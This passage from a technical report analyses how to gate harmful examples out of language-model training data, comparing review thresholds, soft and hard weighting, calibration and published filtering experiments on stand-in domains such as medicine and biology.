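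Nearly all of the shrinkage is at the top, where the cut-off for dropping an example falls from a posterior of 50% to about 8%. An example with a posterior of 30% would be worth reviewing if the reviewer were perfect, but with this reviewer it is better to drop it, because the chance of letting a harmful example back in outweighs the chance of rescuing a benign one.

A larger model can also be a worse judge of some inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes monitors for cyberattack requests. One kind is a *probe*, a small classifier that needs little compute and reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. In one design, the probe decides alone when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and a prompted language model decides the cases in between. This is the three-way rule with a model as reviewer. When probes and language models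 were tested separately, neither was better on every type of input. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, while the probe selected for further experiments missed 26%. But on short, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, Flash raised false alarms 14% of the time and the probe 7%. Such questions are plausibly the kind that would fall between the two thresholds and go to the language model.

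*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how much a second opinion from an expert model would help a probe that detects high-stakes requests to a language model. It defines the value of a review as the probability the expert gives to the correct label minus the probability the probe gives to it, and trains a second probe to predict this difference. In one case, the first probe correctly gave a wrist scan report a low score, but the report was still among the most uncertain examples. A rule based on uncertainty therefore sent it to the expert, which was nearly certain of the wrong label. In another case, the first probe was confidently wrong about a request for ways to damage a car, so the same rule never sent it to the expert.

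When a strong expert reviewed at most 35% of inputs, their method scored 4.0 points higher on AUC and 2.8 points higher on accuracy than sending the most uncertain inputs. The gains were almost as large when both methods sent the same number of inputs, so most of the benefit came from choosing better cases. With a weak expert, which was worse than the probe on average, few inputs gained from a review, and replacing the probe's score with the expert's could make results worse. The size of the gain may not carry over to filtering training data in which 2% of examples are harmful, because half of the test inputs were high-stakes and none of this involved training data.

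Some doubt will remain even with an excellent reviewer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates the errors of a classifier that can abstain into several parts, including noise in the labels. A page that explains a software flaw may be useful to both attackers and defenders, and two experts could reasonably label it differently. A third opinion won't settle that disagreement, so the developer has to decide what counts as harmful.

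### A fixed number of reviews

In practice the developer often has a fixed number of reviewers instead of a price per review. In Pietraszek's version, if examples arrive at rate c and a person can check them at rate m, the classifier can abstain on at most a fraction m/c of them. If a reviewer, human or machine, can check 50,000 of the million examples, the limit is 5%, much less than the 26% the developer would like to review.

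The developer should review the examples where a review reduces expected cost the most. Without a review, the gate would make the automatic decision with the lower expected cost, so a perfect review saves the smaller of p·c_h and (1 − p)·c_b. This saving is largest where the two are equal, which is at the best single threshold. With a cost ratio of 49, that is a posterior of 2% and a score of 1.00. Franc and colleagues' result implies the same choice, since these examples have the highest risk.

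The best 50,000 examples to review have scores between about 0.99 and 1.22. Almost all of this band lies above the threshold of 1.00, because the benefit of a review falls quickly below the threshold and slowly above it. Reviewing these examples rescues about 47,400 benign ones that the gate would have dropped, and stops only about 28 leaks. Most of the benefit comes from rescuing benign examples, even though a leak is 49 times as bad as losing one, because the threshold already accounts for the harm of leaks by discarding a great many benign examples. Recovering some of these is the best use of a small number of reviews. Reviewing the 50,000 examples just below the threshold instead would stop about 830 leaks. With each leak counted as 49 benign examples, that is worth about 40,700 benign examples, compared with 48,700 for the best choice.

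Sending the examples with posteriors closest to 50% for review would also do worse. These are nearly all the examples above a score of 1.76, and reviewing them would rescue about 38,400 benign ones. Closeness to 50% is therefore a poor guide to which examples to review when one kind of error is worse than the other. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) makes a similar point with simulated data in which one case in ten is positive. Its three methods each set aside 30% of the cases, and which cases they should set aside depended heavily on how performance was measured.

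A fixed review quota can also be too large, so that some reviews do no good or, with a weak reviewer, do harm. Pona and colleagues instead use labelled data to set a threshold on the predicted value of a review, so that the share of examples reviewed stays within the budget with 90% confidence. Their method can leave part of the budget unused, and it decides on each input as it arrives. A developer can rank a whole pretraining set before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the attempts arrive batch by batch, so a threshold is more practical than a ranking.

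### When the stated probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule assumes that the classifier knows the true posteriors. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) argue in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that real classifiers only estimate them, so the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and abstentions.

Suppose a detector reports twice the true odds that an example is harmful. With c = 0.2, the developer wants to set aside examples whose true probability of being harmful is between 20% and 80%, which the detector reports as between 33% and 89%. Requiring 80% confidence for both labels sets aside reported probabilities between 20% and 80%, which are true probabilities between 11% and 67%. Changing the required confidence doesn't fix this, because the band stays centred on a reported 50%. Fumera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each class.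 Here the developer would accept "harmful" only at a reported confidence of at least 89%, and "benign" only at 67% or more, which restores the correct band.

They tested the idea on remote-sensing images of farmland that combined optical and radar data, using two classifiers that assigned each pixel to one of five kinds of crop or ground. For abstention rates up to 20%, class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule. However, they tuned the thresholds on the same test pixels that they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a test set better than one can, so the experiment probably overstates the advantage. The theory guarantees only that some set of class-specific thresholds does at least as well as Chow's single threshold, which must be true because the developer can set them all to Chow's value.

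*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) points out that Chow's rule does not need the exact posterior. With c = 0.2, the decision depends only on which side of 20% and of 80% the posterior lies, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The paper proves that two ordinary classifiers are enough, each trained with different costs for the two kinds of error so that its boundary falls at one of the cut-offs. For the review band above, the boundaries would be at posteriors of 1% and 50%.

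*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (Sousa and Cardoso, 2018) shows, though, that the boundaries of two separately trained classifiers can cross, so their combined answer makes no sense for some examples. The paper's method avoids this by training both boundaries together. A gate that puts two cut-offs on one score doesn't have this problem, because the lower cut-off always stays below the upper one.

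For such a gate, the objection and the reply lead to much the same practice. The developer should have the better judge label a sample, then place each cut-off where the observed share of harmful examples reaches the required level. This is safer than computing the cut-offs from the detector's stated probabilities, because an overconfident guard model, with most of its probabilities near 0 or 1, would send almost nothing to review however often it was wrong. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* describes a common procedure of this kind, in which an expensive model labels a sample and the system picks a threshold that appears to meet a quality target. That target is agreement with the expensive model, so the procedure does not detect the expensive model's own mistakes.

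The lower cut-off is harder to place because harmful examples are rare near it. Among 1,000 labelled examples with scores near 0.66, about 10 would be harmful, give or take 3. From such a sample, the developer could put the cut-off anywhere between about 0.47 and 0.78. But an error of that size would raise the total cost by only 1% to 3%, since reviewing an example costs nearly the same as keeping it in that range.

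## When does a soft gate beat a hard one?

A developer who can't get a better judge can still hedge on a doubtful example by keeping part of its update. A soft gate does this across the whole range of scores. Whether it helps depends on what the developer wants to minimise.

### If only the totals matter

If the trained model's quality depends only on the total harmful weight that the gate passes and the total benign weight that it removes, then no soft gate can beat the best hard one.

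A soft gate removes a fraction 1 − w(s) of every update at score s. Over a large dataset, this removes as much harmful and benign weight as dropping each example at random with probability 1 − w(s). The Neyman-Pearson lemma also covers rules that flag at random, so for every soft gate, there is a hard threshold on the likelihood ratio that removes the same benign weight and lets through no more harmful weight.

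This holds even if harm isn't proportional to the leak. The model might learn most of what it will from the first thousand leaked malware examples, or the leak might have no effect until it reaches some critical size. As long as a larger leak never improves the model, the hard gate is at least as good as the soft one.

With a fixed price on each error, one can see the same thing example by example. If p is the example's posterior, c_h the cost of a leak and c_b the cost of a lost benign example, a weight of w has the expected cost

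p · c_h · w + (1 − p) · c_b · (1 − w)

This is a straight line in w, so it is lowest at one end, and the best weight is 0 or 1. A weight in between is equally good only when the line is flat.

The gate w(s) = 1 − Φ((s − t)/τ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, shows how much softness worsens filtering. The weight is one half at s = t and falls more gradually when τ is larger. The fraction removed, Φ((s − t)/τ), is also the probability that s plus mean-zero normal noise with standard deviation τ exceeds t. Softening the gate therefore has the same effect on the totals as adding that noise to the detector's score and then using a hard threshold at t.

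In the running example, the noise raises the standard deviation of both classes from 1 to √(1 + τ²), while their means stay 2 apart. To keep the benign loss at 5%, the developer has to set t to 1.645 · √(1 + τ²). The share of harmful weight removed is then

Φ(2/√(1 + τ²) − 1.645)

| Softness τ | Midpoint t | Harmful weight removed | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard gate) | 1.645 | 64% | 7,226 |
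| 0.25 | 1.70 | 62% | 7,700 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 56% | 8,900 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 41% | 11,800 |
| 2 | 3.68 | 23% | 15,500 |

Softening the gate slightly does little harm, but at τ = 1 the developer loses as much as if the detector's AUC had fallen from 0.92 to 0.84.

A developer might instead weight each example by the probability that it is benign, 1 − p. In the running example, this removes only 24% of the harmful weight, along with 1.6% of the benign weight. A hard gate that removed the same share of benign weight would remove 44% of the harmful weight. At a base rate of 2%, most harmful examples have a low p, so they keep most of their weight.

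### If the updates are noisy

The argument for hard gates leaves out sampling noise. Gradients from individual examples vary a great deal, and training relies on averaging many of them. Removing benign examples makes the average noisier, and how much noisier depends on how the weight is spread as well as on its total. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

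which is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as noisy as the weighted one. For a hard gate it is simply the number of examples kept. Now take 1,000 examples with weight 1 and 1,000 doubtful ones with weight 0.5. The effective sample size is 1,500² / 1,250 = 1,800. Halving the weight of the doubtful examples halves the harm they do, but they still add 800 effective examples out of a possible 1,000. This is the best argument for a soft gate.

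To find the best weights, suppose training should follow the average benign gradient. Let the average harmful gradient differ from it by a distance D, and let single gradients scatter around their class average with standard deviation σ. Scale the weights to add up to 1, since the learning rate can make up for their overall size. The expected squared error of the weighted average is then approximately

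D² · (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ)² + σ² · (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The sum in the first bracket is the harmful share of the total weight, which we call A, so the first term is the squared bias from harmful updates. The second term is the sampling variance, σ²/n_eff.

At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one example to another can't reduce the error. So 2D²A·pᵢ + 2σ²·wᵢ must have the same value for every example that still has any weight. Solving for the weight gives

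wᵢ proportional to 1 − pᵢ/p*, or 0 if pᵢ is above p*

The best weight therefore falls linearly as the posterior rises, reaching zero at a cut-off p*. An example whose posterior is half the cut-off gets half the weight of one that is certainly benign. The cut-off is the value for which the sum of pᵢ(p* − pᵢ), over all examples below it, equals σ²/D². Adding data makes this sum larger, so p* must fall. A developer with plenty of data should therefore filter more strictly, because a large dataset averages out noise but not bias.

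For the running example, let D be 5% of σ. Bias and noise then contribute equally to the error when there is no gate. The cut-off is a posterior of 8.2%, or a score of 1.74. A score of 0 gives a weight of 0.97, a score of 1 gives 0.76, and a score of 1.5 gives 0.36.

| Gate | Harmful weight kept | Benign weight lost | Effective sample size | Squared error (no gate = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
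| Hard, threshold 1.645 | 7,226 | 49,000 | 938,200 | 60.7 |
| Best hard, threshold 1.39 | 5,420 | 80,600 | 904,800 | 59.7 |
| Best soft, zero above 1.74 | 4,870 | 133,800 | 914,800 | 58.8 |

The best soft gate reduces the error by less than 2% compared with the best hard one. Almost all of the improvement comes from having a gate of either kind. If D is ten times as large, so that harmful updates are much more damaging, the best hard gate has a lower threshold, at a score of about 0.2, and discards 42% of the benign examples. The best soft gate's error is then about 4% lower than the hard gate's. These figures overstate the soft gate's advantage because they assume that the developer knows every posterior exactly.

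### Scaling an update or keeping it at random

A developer can apply a weight of 0.3 by multiplying the update by 0.3, or by keeping the whole update with probability 0.3. Both methods have the same average effect on a step, but the random one adds variance because it sometimes applies the full update and sometimes applies nothing.

If the developer keeps examples at random, the effective sample size is about equal to the number kept, which is the sum of the weights. With scaling, it is the square of that sum divided by the sum of the squared weights. This is never smaller than the sum of the weights, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 cannot increase it. For the best soft gate above, scaling gives 914,800 and random keeping gives about 851,000. With random keeping, the squared error would be about 62.8, which is worse than either hard gate in the table. Random keeping saves computation,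 however, because the model does not process dropped examples, whereas with scaling an example with a weight of 0.01 takes as much computation as any other.

This comparison assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar adaptive optimiser. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. *Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effect of a weighted batch is then no longer the sum of the effects of its examples.

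If only flagged examples affect a parameter, perhaps because it belongs to a rare term used in exploits, multiplying all its gradients by 0.1 makes both the average gradient and the square root in the divisor ten times smaller. The steps stay the same size, so the gate has no effect. Keeping each example with probability 0.1 instead makes the average ten times smaller but the square root only about three times smaller, so the steps shrink to about a third on average. Random keeping therefore suppresses harm better than scaling here, though only a weight of zero removes it completely. Most parameters also receive gradients from many benign examples, which dominate the running average of squares, so a small weight works roughly as intended for them. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat the divisor as fixed for one step, reasoning that it changes slowly.

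Repeated passes over the data weaken the equivalence too. If a model sees an example ten times with a weight of 0.1, the total effect is about as large as that of one pass at full weight. A large enough model can eventually fit every example in a dataset, and then any positive weight produces much the same result, only more slowly. Nguyen and colleagues' warning that small harmful gradients accumulate applies here, and the softmax weights they use never reach exactly zero. With random keeping, the result depends on when the developer samples the examples. Sampling once before training permanently excludes 90% of the examples with a weight of 0.1, while sampling again on each pass includes 65% of them at least once over ten passes.

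### What the theory of example weighting assumes

Several theoretical results seem to favour either soft or hard gates, but they concern somewhat different problems. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (Chiu, Wang and Kominers, 2020) gives the clearest argument for weighting each example by the probability that it is good. In its setting, each example comes from the right distribution with some known probability and is otherwise noise. The aim is to estimate the model's true loss without bias and with as little variance as possible. If all the individual losses have the same variance, the best weights are proportional to these probabilities.

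In this report's notation, this is 1 − p, the gate that removed only 24% of the harmful weight. The two results differ because Chiu and colleagues assume that the expected loss on noise is the same for every model. That is reasonable for images with randomly chosen labels, since no model can predict the labels and the examples only dilute the signal. But a model can learn to predict malware, and every malware example pushes it in a similar direction. The formula with the cut-off p* covers both cases. p* is high when harmful examples push in no consistent direction, because there is little bias to remove. When they do push in a consistent direction, p* is low, and the best soft gate looks much more like a hard one.

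Soft weights also need accurate probabilities. Chiu and colleagues worked on a method that corrects labels and weights each image by the model's confidence in its most probable class. An earlier experiment had attributed almost all of the method's benefit to the label correction. They suspected that poor calibration was the reason and added mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and is known to improve calibration. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with 40% of the labels randomised, accuracy rose from 92.6% to as much as 94.2%. But mixup also makes a model more robust to wrong labels by itself, so this gain can't be credited to better weights.

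Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds*, describe weighting as a soft counterpart to the reject option. They weight each training example by its margin, which for two classes is twice the probability of the more likely label, minus 1. A label that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.8, and one right 55% of the time gets 0.1. They prove a tighter bound on the error in the region where margins are large. If the smallest margin anywhere is 0.01, the bound for the region with margins above 0.1 is ten times tighter than the ordinary one. Over all inputs, the guarantee is in general no better than for ordinary training. The proof requires the estimated weights to be close to the true ones, and the experiments used synthetic data. The paper supports down-weighting examples with unreliable labels but doesn't compare this with dropping them.

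Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) give the strongest theoretical result for hard selection in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*. They study which examples to label and train on when there is only enough money for some of them. They score each example using a *surrogate*, a model that predicts labels better than chance. In their formula, the trained model's error contains the inverse of the effective sample size, multiplied by a term for how informative the favoured examples are. They prove that if all selected examples get equal weight, the best selection is a hard threshold on a particular score, with random choice needed only for ties.

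They compare such rules with a common alternative that keeps each example with some probability π and multiplies its update by 1/π, so that the expected total matches the full dataset's. The error of this method can be arbitrarily many times that of selection without reweighting. In one regression problem where a few inputs are much larger than the rest, it was more than 30 times as large. This is evidence against correcting for selection, but not against soft gates, because a weight of 1/π is above 1 and restores the influence of examples that selection made rare, while a soft gate reduces influence on purpose. The set of all weighting rules also includes every hard threshold, so the best weighting rule can't be worse than the best hard threshold.

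Kolossov and colleagues assume that selection leaves the best parameters unchanged, so training on the full dataset would also lead to the right model given enough examples. They note that if this assumption fails, the error doesn't shrink to zero with more data. Safety gates exist because the assumption fails when the data includes harmful examples. Their theory therefore applies more to choosing among benign examples than to separating benign examples from harmful ones.

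*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) derives the test error of simple linear models for a broad family of weights, including soft ones. But it proves which rule is best only among weights of 0 and 1, so it doesn't settle the comparison either. The best selection depends strongly on the amount of data. With far more examples than input dimensions and a perfectly informed selector, it is best to keep only about two examples per dimension, all of them close to the boundary between the classes. The error then falls in proportion to 1/P instead of 1/√P, where P is the number of examples. With far fewer examples than dimensions, it is best to keep roughly the easiest 54%. If the selector is poor, it is best to keep everything. All of these classification results assume correct labels. Still, the examples nearest a boundary can be the most valuable ones, and a soft gate gives at least some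 weight to benign examples that are hard for a detector to distinguish from harmful ones.

### Experiments that compare weighting with filtering

The most direct comparison, and one of the oldest, is *Reducing the Effects of Detrimental Instances* (Smith and Martinez, 2014). It tested five learning algorithms on 54 small datasets after replacing the labels of up to 40% of the training examples with random ones. Nine classifiers predicted each example's label without having trained on that example. The soft method weighted the example by the share of predictions that matched its given label, and the hard method dropped it if half of them did not match. Both methods therefore used the same score, which is rare in this literature.

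Across 25 combinations of algorithm and noise level, weighting was significantly better than filtering in 6, filtering was significantly better in 7, and the other 12 showed no significant difference. All seven cases where filtering was better had 20% added noise or less, and five of the six where weighting was better had 30% or more. The sixth was the neural network with no added noise, where accuracy was 82.3% with weighting and 81.8% with filtering.

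The neural network is the closest of the five to a language model, and its results look much like the calculation above. With 20% added noise, accuracy was 72.3% without any treatment, 78.2% with filtering and 78.4% with weighting. Either gate therefore added about 6 points, while the choice between them made a difference of only 0.2 points. The comparison slightly favours filtering, because Smith and Martinez chose the 50% threshold by its accuracy on the test data. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and random label errors don't pull a model in one direction as harmful text does.

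Wang and colleagues tested whether adding weights after filtering helps language models. At each training step, their method picks a few examples from a larger pool, then sets non-negative weights so that the combined update points towards better performance on a target task. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model and tested it on questions in eleven languages. Filtering alone scored about 47. Adding weights calculated without accounting for the optimiser gave 46.4, and the results varied much more between runs. Accounting for Adam's rescaling raised the score to 48.9. This gain of nearly 2 points over filtering alone is about the size of the spread between runs (1.7 to 2.6 points), so the evidence that weighting helps is weak. When they combined the weights with a simpler filter, the score peaked at 48.7 but fell to 45.1 by the end of training.

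They also tried allowing negative weights, which reverse updates, and training diverged within a few hundred steps. Their weights measure usefulness for a task, not the probability of harm, but the result still suggests that reversing updates on data a detector flags could make training unstable.

*GATTA* (2026) found no benefit from soft weights in an experiment on graph data, where a model makes predictions about the nodes of a network. The method averages the model's predictions over altered versions of the same input, and its hard filter discards versions whose prediction disagrees with the prediction for the original input. Weighting all the versions by confidence instead was ineffective because some of them gave high confidence to the wrong class. Filtering first and then weighting the rest worked, but no better than filtering alone. The experiment tested predictions rather than training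 updates, but the same failure could easily occur in a gate, since a soft weight helps only if the detector's confidence tracks whether it is right.

Results in other fields favour soft weights when a hard filter would remove something that the rest of the data can't replace. *SPAR* (2026) compared the two methods in offline reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Hard filtering did better on two tasks, scoring 101.9 and 96.1 against 94.9 and 88.4 for soft weights. Soft weights did better on two others, scoring 76.2 and 71.0 against 65.5 and about 40. According to the paper, hard filtering does well where recordings are plentiful, but elsewhere it can remove the only steps that connect one part of the data to another. The hard and soft settings also differed in how sharply the weights favoured good actions, so softness may not account for the whole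 difference.

*Semantics-Aware Denoising* (2026) makes a similar point about recommender systems. It gives suspicious clicks a low weight but never less than a fixed minimum, because an unusual click may be a mistake or may show a new interest. Setting the minimum to zero made recommendations worse. The paper calls that version hard filtering, but its weights still fall gradually, so the result shows the value of giving every group of examples at least some weight.

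The argument from totals doesn't account for a hard gate removing a whole topic. Suppose nearly all texts on defending against a certain attack score about 2, so a hard gate at 1.645 removes them. If the first few texts on a topic teach the most, a soft gate that keeps a tenth of their weight would be better. But the first few texts on the attack itself may also teach the most, so a tenth of the harmful weight could do most of the damage. A soft gate helps only if returns diminish faster for useful knowledge than for harmful knowledge, which is not guaranteed. A developer who wants to preserve a topic could also keep a random tenth of its documents in full or, better, have someone choose which to keep.

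The largest reported advantage for soft weights comes from robotics. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on three tasks, including putting a marker into a pouch and zipping it closed. A hard threshold on a learned estimate of each step's value kept only 19% to 27% of the steps from the robot's own attempts. The soft method gave steps from successful attempts average weights between 0.68 and 0.86. After equal practice, the soft method succeeded in 60%, 78% and 22% of trials on the three tasks, and even a simplified version of it beat the hard threshold on all of them.

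The soft method also differed from the hard one in its estimate of value and in its more careful handling of attempts where a human had stepped in. It gave every step from a failed attempt a weight of zero, so it was a hard gate followed by soft weights, the same shape as the best gate in the noise calculation. The hard threshold it beat may have been too strict.

### Which is safer when the estimates are wrong?

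Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that soft weights have a "higher performance ceiling" but need precise estimates, while hard selection is coarser but more robust to errors in those estimates. This is a position paper, and they don't test the claim.

The running example supports it only in part. Suppose the detector reports twice or half the true odds of harm, and the developer builds the gate from the noise calculation without noticing. The squared error of the soft gate rises from 58.8 to about 60. A hard gate set from the same wrong probabilities does worse, with an error between 61 and 62, because its whole threshold moves. But the developer can instead set the hard gate's threshold by counting errors on labelled examples, which brings the squared error back to 59.7 as long as the detector still ranks the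 examples correctly. This method can't replace the probabilities in a soft gate, because all its weights depend on them.

Small mistakes in placing the threshold also do little harm. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) studies models that learn to match images with captions. Its synthetic experiment used 10,000 pairs, 30% of them correct. Training on all the pairs gave an error of 16.5 (in units of 10⁻⁴), while keeping the best-scoring 50%, 30% or 20% gave 8.7, 9.1 and 9.9. Only much stricter filters did real damage, with the error reaching 28.8 when 1% of the pairs were kept.

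## What does a model learn when a pretraining filter makes mistakes?

The earlier calculations assign a penalty to each leaked harmful example and each lost benign one, but they can't determine how large the penalties should be. That depends on how much a model learns from harmful text that gets past the filter, and how much worse it performs when benign text is removed. Researchers can measure both directly by filtering the same data in several ways and training a new model on each version. Those who have done this used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as virology, medicine or the Spanish language, and models far smaller than commercial ones.

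### A filter that removes too much on purpose

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. To build their blocklist, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on subjects relevant to biological weapons, then kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of these papers than of biology in general. Their strong filter used the blocklist alone. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in annealing, a shorter final phase with more scientific text. A weaker version sent the suspicious annealing documents to a classifier before removing any, and removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase.

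The classifier read long documents in chunks, and the filter removed a document if any chunk's estimated probability of harm was above 0.0105. If those estimates are right, the cost rule for thresholds supports this cut-off when letting a harmful document through is about 94 times as bad as losing a benign one.

On a test set in which about 36% of the documents were harmful, the blocklist alone, without the classifier, had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. These figures imply that it flagged about 69% of the benign documents. Its false positive rate on the real training data must be far lower, since it flagged only 8.42% of all documents there. The test was harder because its benign documents included many general biology papers, as well as web pages that the blocklist had already flagged.

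The choice of web pages also makes the recall less informative than it looks. The blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test, so it could not miss any of them. Its roughly 190 misses must all have been scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The test therefore can't show how often the blocklist misses a web page that explains something dangerous in plain words. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure error rates on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

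They looked at random samples of what the weaker filter removed. These included a news report on oil prices that mentioned Covid, an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. They concluded that the false positive rate was probably high.

Even so, the models lost little general knowledge. The table below gives two scores for hazardous biology. In the first test, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks one. The second test presents each answer separately and takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both. MMLU is a broad test of school and university subjects.

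| Filter | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, answers shown separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in annealing | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

On the second test, all the filtered models scored close to guessing. On the first, the most effective filter left exactly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, and the others left more. Some of that remaining lead may come from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which O'Brien and colleagues suspected in a related result, and some may come from facts that got past the filter. We can't separate the two from the scores alone.

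Comparing the second and third rows shows that using the classifier in annealing kept about 3.9 million more documents eligible for training, while the average of the two hazardous scores rose only from 29.9% to 30.4%. With a single model per filter, a difference that small could be due to chance. The classifier probably restored mostly benign documents, which was the purpose of the second stage.

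Letting in documents that the classifier rates as fairly suspicious would be more informative. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model this way, using a classifier threshold of 0.5 that removed only 0.94% of the main documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents, but they left that model out of their comparison of filters.

The filtered models also lacked most of the hazardous knowledge even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. But the models could use hazardous information well when it was in the prompt.

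### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford measured how much a developer gains by filtering tokens instead of whole documents. They wanted to remove medicine and keep everything else, including biology. They varied the thresholds of a token classifier and a document classifier so that each removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset.

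Among models that performed equally poorly on medicine, those trained with token filtering did better on biology than those trained with document filtering. The advantage came from the smaller unit, which let the filter remove the same medical text with less of the text around it. The token classifier was not more accurate. It had an F1 of 0.89 on its own test labels, while the document classifier had 0.94.

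A model can also learn from small fragments that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional quotations in its English training documents. A filter that classified whole documents would have labeled these as English and kept the French.

To express the effect on medicine, they compare each filtered model with unfiltered models of different sizes. They find the amount of computation at which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well, and divide the filtered model's computation by it:

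slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 times for document filtering and over 7,000 times for the version of token filtering that replaces medical tokens with a placeholder. The second figure is probably rough, because it seems to extend the trend beyond the models they trained. In the training recipe they followed, computation grows with the square of the model's size, so dividing the computation by 7,000 gives a model of about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in their main series had 61 million.

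The effect was also large on two sets of medical exam questions, where the token-filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their scores fell slightly in biology and did not fall noticeably in subjects outside biology and medicine.

The slowdown grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for large developers, but a filtered model still gets better at medicine as it grows. Suppose a developer trained a filtered model with 100,000 times the computation of Rathi and Radford's largest, and the slowdown stayed at 7,000. The model would then predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 14 times the computation of their largest. If the slowdown kept growing with scale, the filtered model would know less than that. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter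 misses.

### Which labelling errors do the most damage

Rathi and Radford also made their filter worse on purpose. They took the labels of their best token classifier, which disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipped some at random in both directions. Flipping 5% of them, for example, raises the error rate to about 15%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The first flips sharply reduced the slowdown on medicine, and further flips made less difference.

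Simple arithmetic explains at least part of this. Flipping a share r of the labels changes the share of harmful text that leaks from 1 − TPR to

(1 − TPR) · (1 − r) + TPR · r

If a filter catches 99% of harmful text, flipping 5% of its labels raises the leak from 1% to 5.9%, almost six times as much. The gate in the running example catches only 64%, and the same flips raise its leak from 36.1% to 37.5%. A few mistakes increase a good filter's leak much more because so little harmful text got past it before.

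Random flips spread the missed text evenly across all of medicine, whereas a real detector might catch nearly everything about surgery and miss most text about herbal poisons. The average loss on medical text could then look good even though the model had learned one dangerous subtopic almost completely.

A developer with a poor detector can still lower the threshold. Rathi and Radford argue that this works if the model is large enough. A very aggressive filter removes nearly all the harmful text and much of the benign text, but a large model can learn the benign subjects from what remains. In their experiments, more aggressive thresholds gave a better combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere as the models grew. For a given model size, however, more aggressive thresholds also made the model worse at everything.

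In the running example, the developer would have to lower the threshold from 1.645 to about −0.33 to catch 99% of the harmful examples. The number of harmful examples that leak through would fall from 7,226 to 200, but the number of benign examples lost would rise from 49,000 to about 615,000, or 63% of the benign data. By the cost rule, this threshold is best only if a leak is about 700 times as bad as losing a benign example. To train for as long as before, the developer would have to go through the remaining data about 2.7 times, which would also repeat the leaked examples.

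The experiment is limited evidence for the argument because Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of only their best classifier, and only with models of up to 521 million parameters. A bad classifier may give some kinds of harmful text its lowest scores, and a threshold low enough to catch that text would also remove a great deal of benign text.

Poor training labels need not produce an equally poor token filter. Token classifiers were only slightly worse filters when each training token simply took the label of its whole sentence or document. They could also improve on the labels of a weaker classifier that they learned from, which document classifiers failed to do.

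Errors do more damage if the developer also reverses updates, because the model can then both miss out on wrongly flagged text and be trained against it. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with this kind of reversal, called suppression, which trains the model against text from the unwanted domain during pretraining. It did not vary the quality of the classifier, so the size of the extra damage is unknown.

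### Sending harmful updates to parameters that can be deleted

All these filters give each example a single weight for the whole model. Selective Gradient Masking, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), gives each example two weights, one for the parameters to keep and one for a small group that are deleted after training. In the larger of the paper's two experiments, the removable parameters in each layer belong to one of its 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately.

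A detector first sorts the training examples into confidently harmful, confidently benign, and everything else. Training then treats the groups differently:

| Detector's verdict | Removable parameters during prediction | Weight on kept parameters' update | Weight on removable parameters' update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | active | 0 | 1 |
| Benign | switched off | 1 | 0 |
| Unsure | active | 1 | 1 |

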